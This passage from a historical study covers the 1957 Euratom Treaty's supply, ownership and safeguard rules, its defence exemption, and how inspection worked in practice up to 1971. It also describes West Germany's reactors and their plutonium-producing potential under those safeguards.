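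Adenauer could also sign without giving up his hopes. The defence exemption applied to the defence plants of any member, not just France's. The promise of 1954 kept West Germany from using the exemption to make atomic weapons at home, but Adenauer had begun to describe that promise as revocable. The American diplomat Elim O'Shaughnessy reported from Bonn in January 1957 that the Germans were by no means convinced that the supply monopoly was in their interest. He thought they had conceded it for political reasons and regarded integration as a "means for making German policy more influential".

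## What the treaty of 1957 required and what it left free

The Euratom Treaty came into force on 1 January 1958, the same day as the treaty that created the common market. Most of its 225 articles deal with building up a nuclear industry. Article 1 of the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom)* (1957) gives the Community the task of raising living standards by helping this industry grow quickly. Article 2 lists eight ways of doing this, including research, common safety standards and free trade in specialised equipment. Another is to supervise nuclear materials so that nobody diverts them from their intended use.

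A Commission of five people, each from a different country, ran the Community and could not take instructions from any government. A Council of ministers from the six governments made the larger decisions, and a Court of Justice settled disputes. The chapters relevant to a German bomb cover supply (Articles 52 to 76), safeguards (Articles 77 to 85) and ownership (Articles 86 to 91). These articles have the same numbers in the consolidated version of the *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*.

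### The Supply Agency

Article 52 gives the Supply Agency a right of option on all nuclear material produced in member states. A company that mines uranium or makes plutonium inside the Community has to offer it to the Agency before using, transferring or storing it. If the Agency wants the material, it signs a contract with the producer. If it does not, the producer may process the material further and offer the Agency the result, or sell the material abroad with the Commission's permission, on terms no more favourable to the buyer than those the Agency turned down. Special fissile material may be exported only through the Agency.

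The Agency's second power is the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. A German electricity company, for example, cannot order enriched uranium from the United States on its own. Under Article 60 it has to tell the Agency how much it needs, of what quality, from where, when, at what price and for what use. The Agency compares the orders it receives with what producers are offering, and if there is not enough material, it divides the supply in proportion to the orders. It has to fill every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it. The Commission appoints the Agency's director-general and can veto the Agency's decisions.

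The Agency's monopoly has exceptions. Users may buy abroad for a year at a time if the Commission finds that the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable period or charges far too much. This was one of the points the Germans had won in the negotiations. Article 62 also lets a company that produces plutonium use it for its own needs, store it with the Agency's permission, or pass it to companies with which it has a declared connection. The Agency's option on plutonium therefore doesn't mean that the plutonium moves to a common store.

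Article 223 favors members that had already begun nuclear programs. For the treaty's first ten years, reactors that start up within seven years of its entry into force get priority for uranium from their own country and for material supplied under earlier bilateral agreements. Enrichment plants get the same priority. The article doesn't mention any country, but France stood to gain the most because it mined its own uranium and was already building reactors.

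Article 52 also bars the Agency from discriminating between users according to what they want the material for. Ballreich (1958), in *Die Europäische Atomgemeinschaft (EURATOM)*, an article in a German journal of international law, concluded that an order for bomb material therefore does not have to wait behind an order for peaceful purposes. He observed that central supply was supposed to help prevent misuse of atomic energy, but that only West Germany had renounced making nuclear weapons.

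Ballreich did not mention an exception in the same sentence of the treaty. The Agency may discriminate if the intended use "is unlawful" or breaks a condition that an outside supplier has placed on the material. The treaty does not define "unlawful" or specify which law applies. West Germany's 1954 promise not to make atomic weapons on its territory is an obvious candidate, since it was part of a binding protocol. The Agency would therefore have had good grounds for refusing a German order for bomb material, but none for refusing a French one unless an outside supplier had set conditions.

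### Who owned the plutonium

Article 86 gives the Community ownership of special fissile material that is subject to safeguards and is produced or imported by a state, person or company in the six countries. Natural uranium and other source material stay with their owners under national law. According to *Euratom* (Vassanelli 1969), a review of the Community's powers in an American law journal, the Community owns plutonium from the moment it is produced, even if nobody in Brussels knows it exists.

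Article 87 gives holders of fissile material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards, the Agency's right of option and the safety rules. Euratom got the ownership of the material that Monnet's committee had wanted for it, but not the right to refuse its military use.

The Community does not have to pay for its title to the material. The Agency keeps a special account for these transfers. If a reactor operator produces plutonium worth a million marks, the Agency credits the operator with a million for the plutonium the Community has acquired, then debits the operator the same amount because the plutonium stays in the operator's hands. The two entries cancel out. If the plutonium later loses value, the operator bears the loss.

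Even Euratom's own lawyers were puzzled about what was left of ownership after this. In 1961, Mathijsen's *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom* gave one of its legal advisers' view that private ownership of nuclear material had simply seemed unacceptable when the governments drafted the treaty. In practice, he found, holders could not sell the material as their own, Euratom could reclaim anything they shipped out of the Community without permission, and no authority could seize the material without the Court of Justice's permission. He called the Community's rights essentially administrative. Ballreich gave a more commercial reason for them. The United States and Britain had similar rules and would find it easier to supply a Community whose rules matched theirs.

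Article 86 mattered to the French weapons programme because it tied the Community's ownership of fissile material to safeguards. Mathijsen and Ballreich both understood this ownership to exclude material for military purposes. On their reading, ownership would end when the safeguards ceased to apply, so France would not have to buy plutonium from Euratom, or ask for its release, before making a bomb with it.

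### What inspectors compare

Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts ores, source material or special fissile material from the use that its holder declared, and that everyone respects the supply rules and any safeguards promises the Community has made to an outside country or organisation.

Mathijsen called the first part "conformity-control". An inspector compares what a company is doing with what it told the Commission it would do. A company that declares enriched uranium for a research reactor but puts it in a power reactor has diverted it, although both uses are peaceful. Vassanelli pointed out that a state would also break its obligations if it declared a military use and then switched to a peaceful one without telling anyone.

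This was far from a ban on military use, but not everyone noticed. Ballreich's list of the Community's tasks included checking that members used nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. Article 77 does not contain that requirement, and his own comments on Article 52 show why it could not.

On 20 December 1957 the OEEC, the wider group of 17 countries in which Britain had preferred to cooperate, adopted its own convention on nuclear controls, with a stricter test than Euratom's. Its object, according to the British foreign ministry's text, FCDO (1960), was to ensure that the joint undertakings, materials and services concerned "shall not further any military purpose". But it covered only joint projects and whatever the OEEC's nuclear agency supplied or supervised, so a government could keep the rest of its nuclear industry out. The IAEA's controls likewise reached only material it had supplied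 and countries that volunteered, as Mathijsen noted, whereas Euratom's applied automatically to every member and to all its ores and nuclear material. The six had accepted a much weaker test on much more material. This suited France, and it also meant that a West German government could not choose which of its civilian plants to open to inspection.

If a foreign government sells uranium on condition that nobody uses it for weapons, and the Community accepts that condition, the second part of Article 77 requires the Commission to enforce it. Mathijsen reported that the United States, Britain and Canada had agreed to rely on Euratom's inspectors for what they supplied. A member that used imported fuel could therefore have less freedom than one that used its own, whatever the treaty allowed in general.

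Operators of plants that produce, separate or use nuclear material must declare the plants' basic technical characteristics to the Commission. They must also keep records that let the Commission account for the material, including material in transit. The Commission must approve the chemical method used at reprocessing plants, as far as safeguards require, because the method affects how well inspectors can measure the plutonium.

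Under Article 80, the Commission may require a company to deposit surplus plutonium or enriched uranium with the Agency or in a store that the Commission can supervise. Surplus here means material that the company is not using and does not have ready for use. The company can have it back immediately on request, so the deposit is useful for warning but not much of an obstacle to making a bomb.

### Does the treaty forbid a bomb?

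Nothing in the treaty directly requires members to give up nuclear weapons. The preamble expresses the hope that nuclear energy will advance the cause of peace, and Article 2 mentions peaceful uses in connection with foreign relations, but neither passage imposes such an obligation. Article 192 requires members not to endanger the treaty's objectives, but the objective is a strong nuclear industry, which a country can have while also possessing nuclear weapons.

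Article 34 comes closest to a restriction. A state that plans "particularly dangerous experiments" must take extra health precautions and first ask the Commission's opinion. If the effects might reach another member's territory, the state needs the Commission's assent. An atomic test fits that description fairly well, so the article, read literally, could have let the Commission object to a test whose fallout might drift into Italy or Belgium. It would not have prevented a state from making or keeping a bomb.

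Judges later held that military activities fall outside the treaty altogether. The Commission had sued Britain for withholding information about the dismantling of a military reactor called Jason and the disposal of its waste. The Court of Justice dismissed the claim on 12 April 2005, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission's case against UK for failing to fulfil its health and safety* (2005). Nuclear Engineering International quotes the judges as saying that the treaty "is not applicable to uses of nuclear energy for military purposes". In a case summarised by Estates Gazette, a British court took the same view, partly because the treaty's recitals and list of tasks never mention nuclear weapons.

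According to the abstract on InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Court argued mainly from the common market treaty signed the same day. That treaty has clauses that protect members' defence interests. The Euratom Treaty has none, so the Court reasoned that it cannot have been meant to cover defence at all. This is not entirely convincing, because Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty is a defence clause, although it applies only to safeguards. If the whole treaty already excluded military uses, the French would hardly have needed to fight for that clause.

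Lawyers closer to the negotiations understood the text differently. Mathijsen described Article 84 as the only limit on safeguards, which implies that safeguards cover military material until that article exempts it. Under the Court's broader principle, plutonium might fall outside safeguards as soon as somebody gives it a military purpose. But the judges were ruling on waste rather than safeguards, and they left the wording of Article 84 unchanged. On either reading, a member could make weapons without breaching the treaty.

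### Inspectors and penalties

The powers of inspection are strong where they apply. The Commission must consult a government before first sending an inspector to its territory, but not before that inspector's later visits. The article does not require the government's consent, although Vassanelli read it as allowing a state to turn an inspector away. Inspectors have access "at all times" to places, records and people that deal with material under safeguards, as far as their task requires. The government may send officials with them if the officials do not delay or obstruct the work.

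If someone refuses to let an inspector in, the Commission asks the president of the Court of Justice for an order. The president has three days to decide, which could be long enough for someone to move a few kilograms of metal. Where waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspector gets in.

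Vassanelli also complained that the treaty does not fix how often inspections should take place, and that a government needs advance notice if it wants to send an escort. He recommended more frequent, unannounced inspections.

Under Article 82, an inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Commission, which can direct the government concerned to end it by a set date and informs the Council at the same time. If the government misses the deadline, the Commission or any member state can go straight to the Court. This saves months, because in other disputes the Commission must first hear the government and give a formal opinion. If the Court rules that a state has failed in its obligations, the state must comply, but under the 1957 text the Court cannot fine a state that ignores the ruling.

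The penalties in Article 83 fall on companies and other operators. In order of severity, the Commission can:

- issue a warning
- withdraw special benefits, such as financial or technical help
- put the company under an outside administrator or board for up to four months
- take away some or all of its source material or special fissile material

The treaty counts public bodies as operators too, so the French atomic energy commission could in principle have received a warning like any private firm. The High Authority for coal and steel could impose fines, but Euratom's list of penalties does not include them. Its most severe penalty, withdrawing a company's nuclear material, is better suited to preventing diversion than a fine because it leaves the company with no plutonium to divert.

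The Commission has no police to enforce its penalties. It needs the government's agreement to choose an administrator, and it relies on national authorities to hand over confiscated material. An appeal suspends the penalty unless the Court orders otherwise. Vassanelli concluded that Euratom could do little to a determined offender except deprive it of the benefits of membership. That is a serious threat to a company that needs fuel, but it would matter less to a government that had its own uranium and had told the company to divert the material.

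The treaty runs for an unlimited period and has no clause for leaving or for expelling a member. A state could lawfully escape inspection only by persuading the other five members to change the rules or by using the defence exemption.

### Where safeguards stop

Article 84 begins with the same principle as the supply chapter, that the Commission may not discriminate according to what the material is for. Here the treaty makes no exception for unlawful uses. The exemption follows in the third paragraph. It removes material from safeguards in two situations:

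- The material is meant for defence and is "in the course of being specially processed for this purpose".
- After that processing, it is in a military establishment, placed or stored there "in accordance with an operational plan".

If a government earmarks plutonium for a bomb but leaves it in a civilian store, inspectors can therefore still count it. The plutonium leaves safeguards only when the special processing begins.

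The treaty does not define when this processing begins, which affects how much inspectors can see. If it begins when a workshop shapes plutonium metal into part of a weapon, inspectors could follow the material through the reactor and the reprocessing plant, and would know fairly accurately how much had gone to the military. But a government could argue that processing begins earlier, with the chemical separation of the plutonium, or even in a reactor that burns its fuel briefly to produce the grade best suited to weapons. The Commission might then see almost nothing. The treaty does not appoint anybody to decide the question, or require a government to announce that it is using the exemption.

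Ballreich believed that the conditions in Article 84 would make it possible to establish reliably whether a purpose was military. Eleven years later Vassanelli raised a page of questions about the article, including whether "defence" covers every military use. If it covered only defensive weapons, he noted, a state could keep those from inspectors but would have to let them inspect its offensive weapons, which is absurd. The paragraph also leaves open whether it covers fuel for a nuclear submarine, which is military but not a weapon. France had wanted such a submarine since 1954.

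The two conditions also leave a gap between them. Material that has been specially processed but is waiting in a factory, or is at a base without an operational plan, meets neither. Taken literally, this meant inspectors could ask to see a finished bomb core in a warehouse but lost that right once the army collected it. No government was likely to accept that. Vassanelli raised the question without answering it, and remarked that in practice the Community's authority ended where military use began.

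The treaty has no special rule for material that returns from military to civilian use. But the exemption depends on where the material is and what is happening to it, so plutonium from a dismantled weapon would presumably come under safeguards and Euratom ownership again once it left the military establishment for a civilian reactor.

The Council can adapt safeguards procedures only by a unanimous vote, and every member must ratify any amendment to the treaty. France could therefore block any attempt to narrow the exemption, and West Germany could block any attempt to reserve it for France.

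### Military secrets

Abs warned in 1955 that German companies would have to share their results while the French used military secrecy to avoid sharing theirs. Articles 24 to 28 of the treaty partly support his warning.

The treaty's secrecy rules deal first with what the Community's own laboratories discover. If the Commission thinks that disclosing a result could harm a member's defence interests, it provisionally classifies the result and sends it to the governments, which have three months to propose another grade of secrecy. The strictest grade that any government requests then applies, and only a unanimous Council can lower it. One government can therefore restrict the circulation of a result that all six paid for, although the other governments still receive it.

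For inventions made elsewhere, the duty to share arises when someone applies for a patent. Governments must tell the Commission about applications on nuclear subjects and, if it asks, hand over the contents within 18 months, even when the inventor objects. A government may mark an application secret for defence reasons, but the Commission still passes what it has received to the other governments, which must protect it. The Commission can pass it on to companies or joint undertakings only if the state it came from consents, and that state can refuse only on defence grounds.

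The written terms were better for Bonn than Abs had feared, since a secret French patent application could reach the German government. But a weapons laboratory can protect a bomb design without a patent. If it files no application, there is nothing to pass on, and Article 14 lets the Commission seek only a friendly agreement on unpatented results. The German foreign ministry had asked for a full exchange, but the treaty gave Bonn access only to the military inventions that the French chose to patent.

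### One kilogram of plutonium

Suppose a French reactor runs on uranium from a French mine, so no foreign supplier has set conditions, and the operator extracts a kilogram of plutonium from the spent fuel. The mine had to offer its uranium to the Supply Agency. The operator has declared the reactor's design and keeps records for the Commission. Euratom owns the plutonium, but the operator can keep it for its own needs and declares that it will go into an experimental reactor. Inspectors can come and check.

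If the French government wants a kilogram of plutonium from a civilian plant for a bomb, the operator has to change the declaration, because sending the plutonium to a weapons workshop while it is still declared for research would be a diversion in France as much as anywhere else. Once the special processing starts, the inspectors have to stop and Euratom's ownership ends. The civilian plant's books show that the kilogram has left for defence, so the Commission has no grounds for complaint.

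If a reactor is in West Germany and its declared use is civilian, the same rules apply as in France at every step until the declared use changes. The German operator may separate the plutonium, keep it and use it. The treaty does not limit Germany to a smaller amount of plutonium or a less sensitive kind of plant. If the operator secretly sends the plutonium to a weapons workshop, the Commission has the same remedies as it would against a French operator.

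In the third case, a German firm openly declares a military use. The declaration does not break Article 77, since it is true. The firm has no army and no operational plan, so it could hardly claim the defence exemption without the support of the government in Bonn. With that support, by the wording of Article 84, safeguards would stop when the special processing began, just as in France. If the firm needed more plutonium, the Supply Agency could refuse on the grounds that the use was unlawful. The real barrier to using the kilogram it already had would be the 1954 renunciation.

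Neither the WEU agency, which checked the renunciation, nor Euratom had a clear right to watch the work between the plutonium store and the finished part. The WEU agency could not inspect processes, and Euratom's inspectors had to leave when the special processing began. Euratom could still have given some warning, because the firm would have had to declare the new use or leave a kilogram missing from its accounts.

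The treaty treated all six members alike. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had made no promise like West Germany's in the Paris Agreements, so in 1958 any of them could have used the treaty's exemption for a bomb of its own. France was ahead because it had a weapons programme, but only West Germany was at a legal disadvantage, because of its 1954 renunciation.

Even that disadvantage applied only on West German territory. The renunciation covered manufacture, not possession, so West Germany could lawfully use the exemption for a weapon that an ally had made and West German forces stored. Neither the 1954 protocol nor the Euratom Treaty would have forbidden the German firm to send its kilogram through the Supply Agency to a weapons plant in France, provided no supplier had attached conditions to the uranium.

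## Inspection and supply in practice, 1958–1971

When the treaty came into force, the Euratom Commission in Brussels had the right to inspect nuclear plants in six countries, but it had no inspectors and very little to inspect. Reactors in the Community generated 4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1958, according to the Commission's *Fifth General Report on the Activities of the Community* (1962), and 200 million in 1961. Many companies wanted to buy American reactors, which ran on enriched uranium, and only the United States would sell them this fuel in large quantities.

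### The American agreement and self-inspection

In November 1958 the United States and Euratom signed an agreement for a joint programme of power reactors. The United States agreed to supply 30 tonnes of uranium-235, five thousand times the 6 kilograms it had promised West Germany in 1956. In return, Euratom guaranteed that nobody would use the material for any military purpose, and agreed to check this itself.

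In its agreements with individual countries, the United States normally kept the right to inspect any records and sites needed to verify the buyer's promise, but with Euratom it settled for consultations and exchanges of visits.

Sterling Cole, the American who first headed the IAEA, fought the arrangement that let Euratom inspect itself. He insisted that it undermined the central task of his agency, which was less than a year old. He also expected other regions to demand the same privilege, and warned of a "Latinatom". The US Atomic Energy Commission also objected, and the *New York Times* reported its objections on 8 June 1958. The financier Bernard Baruch, who had presented the first American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, then asked President Eisenhower for an assurance that Euratom would not be inspecting itself, and Eisenhower replied within the week.

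The United States justified the exception by pointing to Euratom's supranational character, which Eisenhower and Dulles had strongly supported. The inspectors at a German plant would work for the Commission, not the West German government, and the other five member governments had their own reasons to want honest figures.

This argument was fairly strong when applied to West Germany alone, since the French could be expected to watch German plants closely, but it was weaker if several members shared a secret. Raflik's *Arms control* describes a secret arms agreement that the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy signed on 25 November 1957, a year before the deal with the Americans. It followed the Franco-German agreement of that January, which covered all military programmes, including atomic ones. The WEU learned of the three-way agreement only afterwards. Cole's objection is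 strongest in a case like this, where half the members might have preferred lax inspections.

The agreement also restricted German companies more than the treaty did. A company could not lawfully send American-supplied fuel, or the plutonium made from it, to a weapons plant in France or anywhere else.

In the autumn of 1961 the United States and Euratom negotiated looser commercial terms. Companies could lease American fuel, use it outside the joint programme and have it reprocessed inside the Community. This would allow plants in Europe to separate plutonium from American fuel, with Euratom's inspectors doing the measuring.

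### Forms, accounts and visits

The Euratom Commission issued its first inspection rules on 18 February 1959. The official English text is headed "Regulation No 2", but its annex and the Commission's later reports call it Regulation 7. *Regulation No 2* (1959) gave operators of existing plants three months to declare the plants' basic technical characteristics. Operators of new plants had to do so at least fifteen days before start-up, or before the first nuclear material arrived if that came sooner.

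Reactor operators had to report the reactor's main uses, heat output and running hours, along with the composition, weight and burn-up of its fuel (burn-up is the energy drawn from each kilogram). Operators of other plants had to send plans and describe their processes, stores, annual capacity and methods of measuring nuclear material.

With these figures, the Commission could estimate how much plutonium a reactor should produce. A reactor running on natural uranium makes a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. One producing 100 megawatts of heat for 300 days a year would make about 27 kilograms, enough for roughly three bombs by the IAEA's measure. The burn-up figure gives a clue to the quality of the plutonium. Very low burn-up means the operator is taking the fuel out early, as a weapons maker would.

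Regulation 8 dealt with bookkeeping. At the end of 1961, 44 companies and other operators were sending the Commission monthly balances and inventories for 86 plants, and ten mining enterprises were sending quarterly statements for 40 mines. Operators also declared 239 imports and exports that year. The number of sites covered by these accounts rose from 56 in March 1960 to 111 a year later and 127 in February 1962.

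Regulation 7, which did not apply to mines, covered 59 sites in March 1960, 72 in March 1961 and 83 in February 1962. The Euratom Commission broke down the last two totals by country:

| Country | Plants declared, March 1961 | Plants declared, February 1962 | Reactors among them, February 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 17 | 18 | 12 |
| Belgium | 11 | 13 | 6 |
| France | 30 | 35 | 18 |
| Italy | 12 | 14 | 8 |
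| Netherlands | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Community | 72 | 83 | 47 |

The reactor count includes research reactors and assemblies too small to sustain a chain reaction. Besides its twelve reactors, West Germany had three laboratories and three plants that processed uranium or made fuel. The only reprocessing plant on the list was in France. Inspectors could therefore count or weigh most of the German material, without the large measurement errors that come with dissolved plutonium.

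Inspections began in May 1960. By the spring of 1962 the inspectors had made 23 visits, ten to industrial plants and thirteen to research installations. At that pace they would have needed about seven years to visit all 83 plants once. The system depended mainly on the operators' paperwork. A company that falsified its monthly balance had a good chance of going years without an inspection, though its figures also had to agree with those of its suppliers and customers. In 2016, by comparison, more than 130 Euratom inspectors made 1,167 visits.

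The Commission reported that companies throughout the Community had met their obligations. It also mentioned "stumbling-blocks" at certain plants.

### French plants with military work

The Commission did not name the country responsible, but France was the only member making plutonium for weapons. The difficult plants were those that mainly produced or extracted fissile material for defence. By April 1962 the Commission had drafted a special provision for them to supplement the accounting rules. It planned to submit the provision to the Council and, if the Council approved, to amend Regulation 7 as well.

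If the defence exemption applied only inside the weapons workshop, inspectors could measure how much plutonium the French plants produced, and officials in Brussels, including Germans, would know roughly how many bombs France could build. The draft provision suggests the Commission was already prepared to give up ordinary reporting at these plants.

The dispute lasted at least until 1964, according to the Agency for the Control of Armaments' *Note sur la limitation quantitative des stocks d'armes atomiques* (1967), a confidential draft by the WEU's inspectors. In 1965 the Euratom Commission announced that it had solved the problem with a system that reconciled defence requirements with the treaty's safeguards. This description does not make clear how much an inspector could see. Meanwhile, France had moved from testing a bomb to series production of bombs, as its defence minister told parliament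 in November 1963.

No German plant qualified for an exemption on military grounds, so the ordinary rules applied to all of them. Inspection was therefore less equal in practice than in the treaty's wording, even though the Commission had written its draft provision for any member with military plants.

### A supply monopoly without a shortage

When the governments fought over the supply monopoly in 1956, they expected uranium to be scarce, but there was a glut instead. From 5 May 1960 a new regulation let buyers of natural uranium negotiate directly with any supplier and then send the contract to the Supply Agency. If the Agency did not object within eight days, the law treated it as having concluded the contract. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) summarises the French government's argument that the Agency had never used even this reduced power.

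The Supply Agency took part in every contract for enriched uranium from the United States. But the American Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know who would use the material and for what before it would sell, and the six countries never made a joint purchase. For a German company, the American check was in one respect stricter than the treaty's controls, because the Americans, unlike the Supply Agency, could refuse to sell.

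France built its own enrichment plant. Its government said it wanted to avoid depending on a foreign monopoly, while the Commission said the plant was for the military programme. The French had offered the Community enriched uranium in 1959, but the Commission had found it too expensive.

The treaty required the Council, after seven years, to either confirm the supply rules or adopt new ones. The Commission proposed changes on 28 November 1964, a month before the seven years were up, but the Council made no decision. The French government held that the whole supply chapter had lapsed and told French companies so in November 1965. It stopped sending the Commission annual reports on uranium prospecting and production, and the French atomic energy commission bought and sold nuclear material without going through the Supply Agency.

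The Euratom side discovered these deals mainly through inquiries in 1968. The French had imported:

- 3,555 kilograms of uranium, enriched to less than 2 percent, from Kahl, the site of West Germany's first nuclear power station
- 116 kilograms of plutonium from the Italian state electricity company
- an unstated quantity of plutonium from Canada

They had also supplied about two tonnes of enriched uranium to an Italian research body. The Italian plutonium alone was more than fourteen times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms. The Commission accused France only of bypassing the Supply Agency, not of diverting any of the material. The uranium from Kahl was useless for a bomb as it stood, but the sale shows that German material could enter France without the Supply Agency knowing.

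The Commission sued France in March 1971. The French argued that the Council was at fault, that nobody had been harmed, and that the Commission itself had stopped seriously applying the rules. The European Court of Justice rejected these arguments on 14 December, holding that it "cannot be presumed that provisions of the Treaty have lapsed". It reasoned that the members had given real powers to a Community of unlimited duration and could take them back only where the treaty expressly said so. The old rules stayed in force until the Council adopted new ones. A government could not use legal uncertainty as an excuse, and the Commission did not have to prove that other members had been harmed.

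The ruling kept the monopoly legally in force but did not revive the central purchasing that Strauss had feared. It may have mattered more for the treaty's other chapters. Adenauer had told his cabinet in 1956 that changed circumstances might release West Germany from the 1954 renunciation. France made a related argument against part of the Euratom Treaty and lost, which would have made it harder for any later German government to claim that its duty to accept inspection had lapsed.

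### The arms agency without a nuclear expert

The WEU's Agency for the Control of Armaments, which was supposed to verify the German renunciation, carried out no nuclear checks in these years. The WEU Council's *Activités de l'Agence pour le contrôle des armements de l'UEO* (1972) lists 468 on-site checks between 1966 and 1971 in all the countries concerned, and notes that the atomic and biological fields were still not subject to its controls. The agency carried out 20 inspections in West Germany in 1960, 18 in 1961 and 22 in 1962, according to Hansard (1963). Those that the British government described in any detail were at missile factories, depots and units.

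The arms agency nevertheless reported that West Germany was making none of the weapons it had renounced. David Ormsby-Gore, a British Foreign Office minister, repeated this to parliament in May 1960. He said that machinery for inspecting the manufacture of atomic weapons was "a little difficult to devise", since the agency had confirmed that nobody was making them (Hansard 1960). This was circular, because an agency with no means of looking for a bomb programme could not confirm that there wasn't one.

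Raflik puts the agency's staff at about twenty experts. None of them was a nuclear specialist. Summaries of WEU papers in *Armaments control*, from CVCE, an online archive of European integration, show that the French opposed hiring one. In April 1959 the French ambassador in London, Jean Chauvel, said his government considered such an appointment unnecessary and premature, although every other delegation disagreed. The agency appealed again for a nuclear expert in November 1961. Its report for 1967 (Agency for the Control of Armaments, 1968) still records the post as unfilled.

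The British government gave a more legalistic explanation. Edward Heath, then a Foreign Office minister, said in March 1962 that the arms agency had no nuclear specialists because the treaty's conditions for fixing the size of weapons stocks had not yet been met (Hansard (1962)). That November he added that no government had notified the WEU of "effective production" on the European mainland (Hansard (1962)). France had tested its first bomb two years earlier. When the French defence minister announced series production in 1963, the agency noted the announcement in its annual report. The following August the minister refused to answer the agency's questions about France's strategic forces.

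The French objection explains the lack of a check on West Germany better than Heath's account does. An expert hired to examine German plants could also have examined French weapons, which France regarded as a purely national matter. Heath's account explains the failure to count French bombs, but West Germany's promise had applied since 1955 regardless of any notification.

The inspectors also needed a firm's consent before they could enter some private factories. This requirement was to last until all seven governments ratified a convention they had signed in December 1957 to give firms legal protection during inspections. At the end of 1971, one of them had still not ratified it.

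In October 1963 Geoffroy de Courcel, the French ambassador in London, reported on an article in *The Times* about France's duty to accept inspection. According to the CVCE summary, his telegram mentions that West Germany might claim that France's refusal released it from its own obligations.

The Agency for the Control of Armaments had to rely on Euratom's published reports. In its draft of June 1967, it proposed asking Euratom for a short annual notice listing the countries where the Commission had satisfied itself that nobody was diverting material and those where the defence exemption had kept its inspectors out. The British government also relied on Euratom. When a member of parliament asked in December 1968 how the government was making sure that West Germany kept its promise, the minister, Fred Mulley, replied that all German nuclear activities were under Euratom safeguards (Hansard).

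Euratom's inspectors were the only international officials who routinely checked West Germany's nuclear material as a whole. Their task was to compare its use with what the operator had declared, not to search for a weapons programme. In March 1975 an official of the arms agency was still reminding his director that the agency did not check whether anyone was making atomic weapons.

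## What West Germany could build under safeguards, 1957–1971

At the end of 1957 West Germany had a small research reactor near Munich and no nuclear power stations. By 1971 it had two heavy-water reactors at Karlsruhe, three large power stations of American design, a pilot plant for extracting plutonium and a programme to enrich uranium in centrifuges. It built all of this under Euratom inspection. West Germany could make plutonium in quantity from 1961, but it had no plant to extract it on any scale until about 1970, so its potential bomb material stayed inside spent fuel for most of this period.

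Kollert (2000), in *Atomtechnik als Instrument westdeutscher Nachkriegs-Außenpolitik*, describes these projects in detail and argues that the government wanted them largely for military reasons. The Federation of German Scientists published the study but, by his account, stopped distributing it within months because members with ties to the nuclear establishment objected. His figures and quotations from committee minutes are useful even where his conclusions go too far.

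### The Karlsruhe reactors

Heisenberg's old team began designing the first German-built reactor, FR2, in Göttingen in 1952, while Adenauer was still negotiating with the western Allies over how large it could be. FR2 used natural uranium and heavy water, and started up at Karlsruhe in March 1961 with a heat output of 12 megawatts. Its stated purposes were to run physics experiments, test materials under neutron bombardment and produce isotopes. Kollert found from internal papers that these isotopes were plutonium-239 and uranium-233, and that the planners wanted to make the uranium-233 from a tonne of thorium.

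At 12 megawatts, FR2 would have made a little over 3 kilograms of plutonium a year. In 1966 the operators raised its output to 44 megawatts, which gave it a nominal capacity of about 10 kilograms a year, slightly more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. British and American analysts in the mid-1960s estimated that FR2 could make only enough plutonium for half a bomb a year, so they must have assumed a lower output or more plutonium per bomb.

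FR2 was fairly easy to inspect. The Euratom Commission could estimate its plutonium from the operator's declarations, and inspectors could count the fuel rods. They would have had more trouble finding an undeclared uranium or thorium rod placed in an experimental channel between visits. They had no grounds to object if spent fuel piled up at Karlsruhe, provided the records were correct.

The second reactor, the MZFR (German for "multi-purpose research reactor"), was much larger. Siemens built it to produce 200 megawatts of heat and 50 of electricity, and when it started up in 1965 it was the largest heavy-water power reactor in the world. Kollert estimates its plutonium output at 15 to 44 kilograms a year, enough for one to five bombs. Output was highest when the fuel stayed in the reactor for only a short time.

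Plutonium was also the main argument for building the MZFR. In February 1959 the head of Siemens's reactor department told the atomic ministry that this type of reactor was the cheapest way to make plutonium quickly. A working group of the German Atomic Commission, the government's advisory body, compared it with a rival design by the amount and composition of the plutonium each would produce. In December 1961 Alfred Boettcher of Degussa, a metals and chemicals company, recommended running the first five or six loads of fuel to only 500 megawatt-days per tonne. This would yield 25 to 30 kilograms of "young plutonium" for research, enough for three bombs. If run this way for a full year, the reactor would have used about 120 tonnes of uranium, making its electricity very expensive.

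Euratom would have noticed such a low burn-up. But the treaty does not set a minimum burn-up, so inspectors would have had no grounds to object if the operator had declared the plutonium for research and used it as declared. West Germany could therefore have openly built up a stock of weapons-quality plutonium under inspection.

The MZFR also had a 26-tonne machine, costing about 20 million marks, that changed fuel while the reactor was running. This made inspection harder, because short irradiation would no longer require an unusual number of shutdowns that inspectors could notice. Inspectors who visited only occasionally would have had to trust the operator's record of each fuel element. Kollert treats the machine as a sign of military purpose, and Siemens's own reactor physicist questioned its cost in a trade journal in 1962. The machine also had an ordinary use, since natural uranium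 fuel needs replacing often.

If both reactors had run at their nominal output, and the MZFR had made only the lower amount of plutonium, they would have produced about 130 kilograms by the end of 1970. That would have been enough for sixteen bombs, but someone would first have had to separate the plutonium from the fuel.

### Reprocessing and centrifuges

The planners had wanted a reprocessing plant from the start. In 1956 they had in mind one that could handle 100 tonnes of fuel a year, the same as the French military plant at Marcoule, and by the end of 1957 they were discussing 500 tonnes. They even hoped to reprocess fuel from imported research reactors, although the suppliers wanted that fuel back. According to their records, they wanted German industry to be able to recover the plutonium and radioactive isotopes itself. Later the government argued that recycled plutonium would make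 nuclear power cheaper and that fast breeder reactors, which are designed to produce more plutonium than they consume, would need it as fuel.

A group of companies including Hoechst, Bayer and Degussa operated the WAK, a pilot plant at Karlsruhe for separating plutonium. Kollert dates its start to 1970. West Germany had signed the NPT, its second promise not to build a bomb, in November 1969, before it could separate plutonium on this scale.

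The WAK's small scale would have limited the measurement errors that make reprocessing plants hard to inspect. If it separated 100 kilograms of plutonium a year and measurements were accurate to within 1 percent, its records could be off by about 1 kilogram a year. Hiding the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb within those errors would have taken about eight years.

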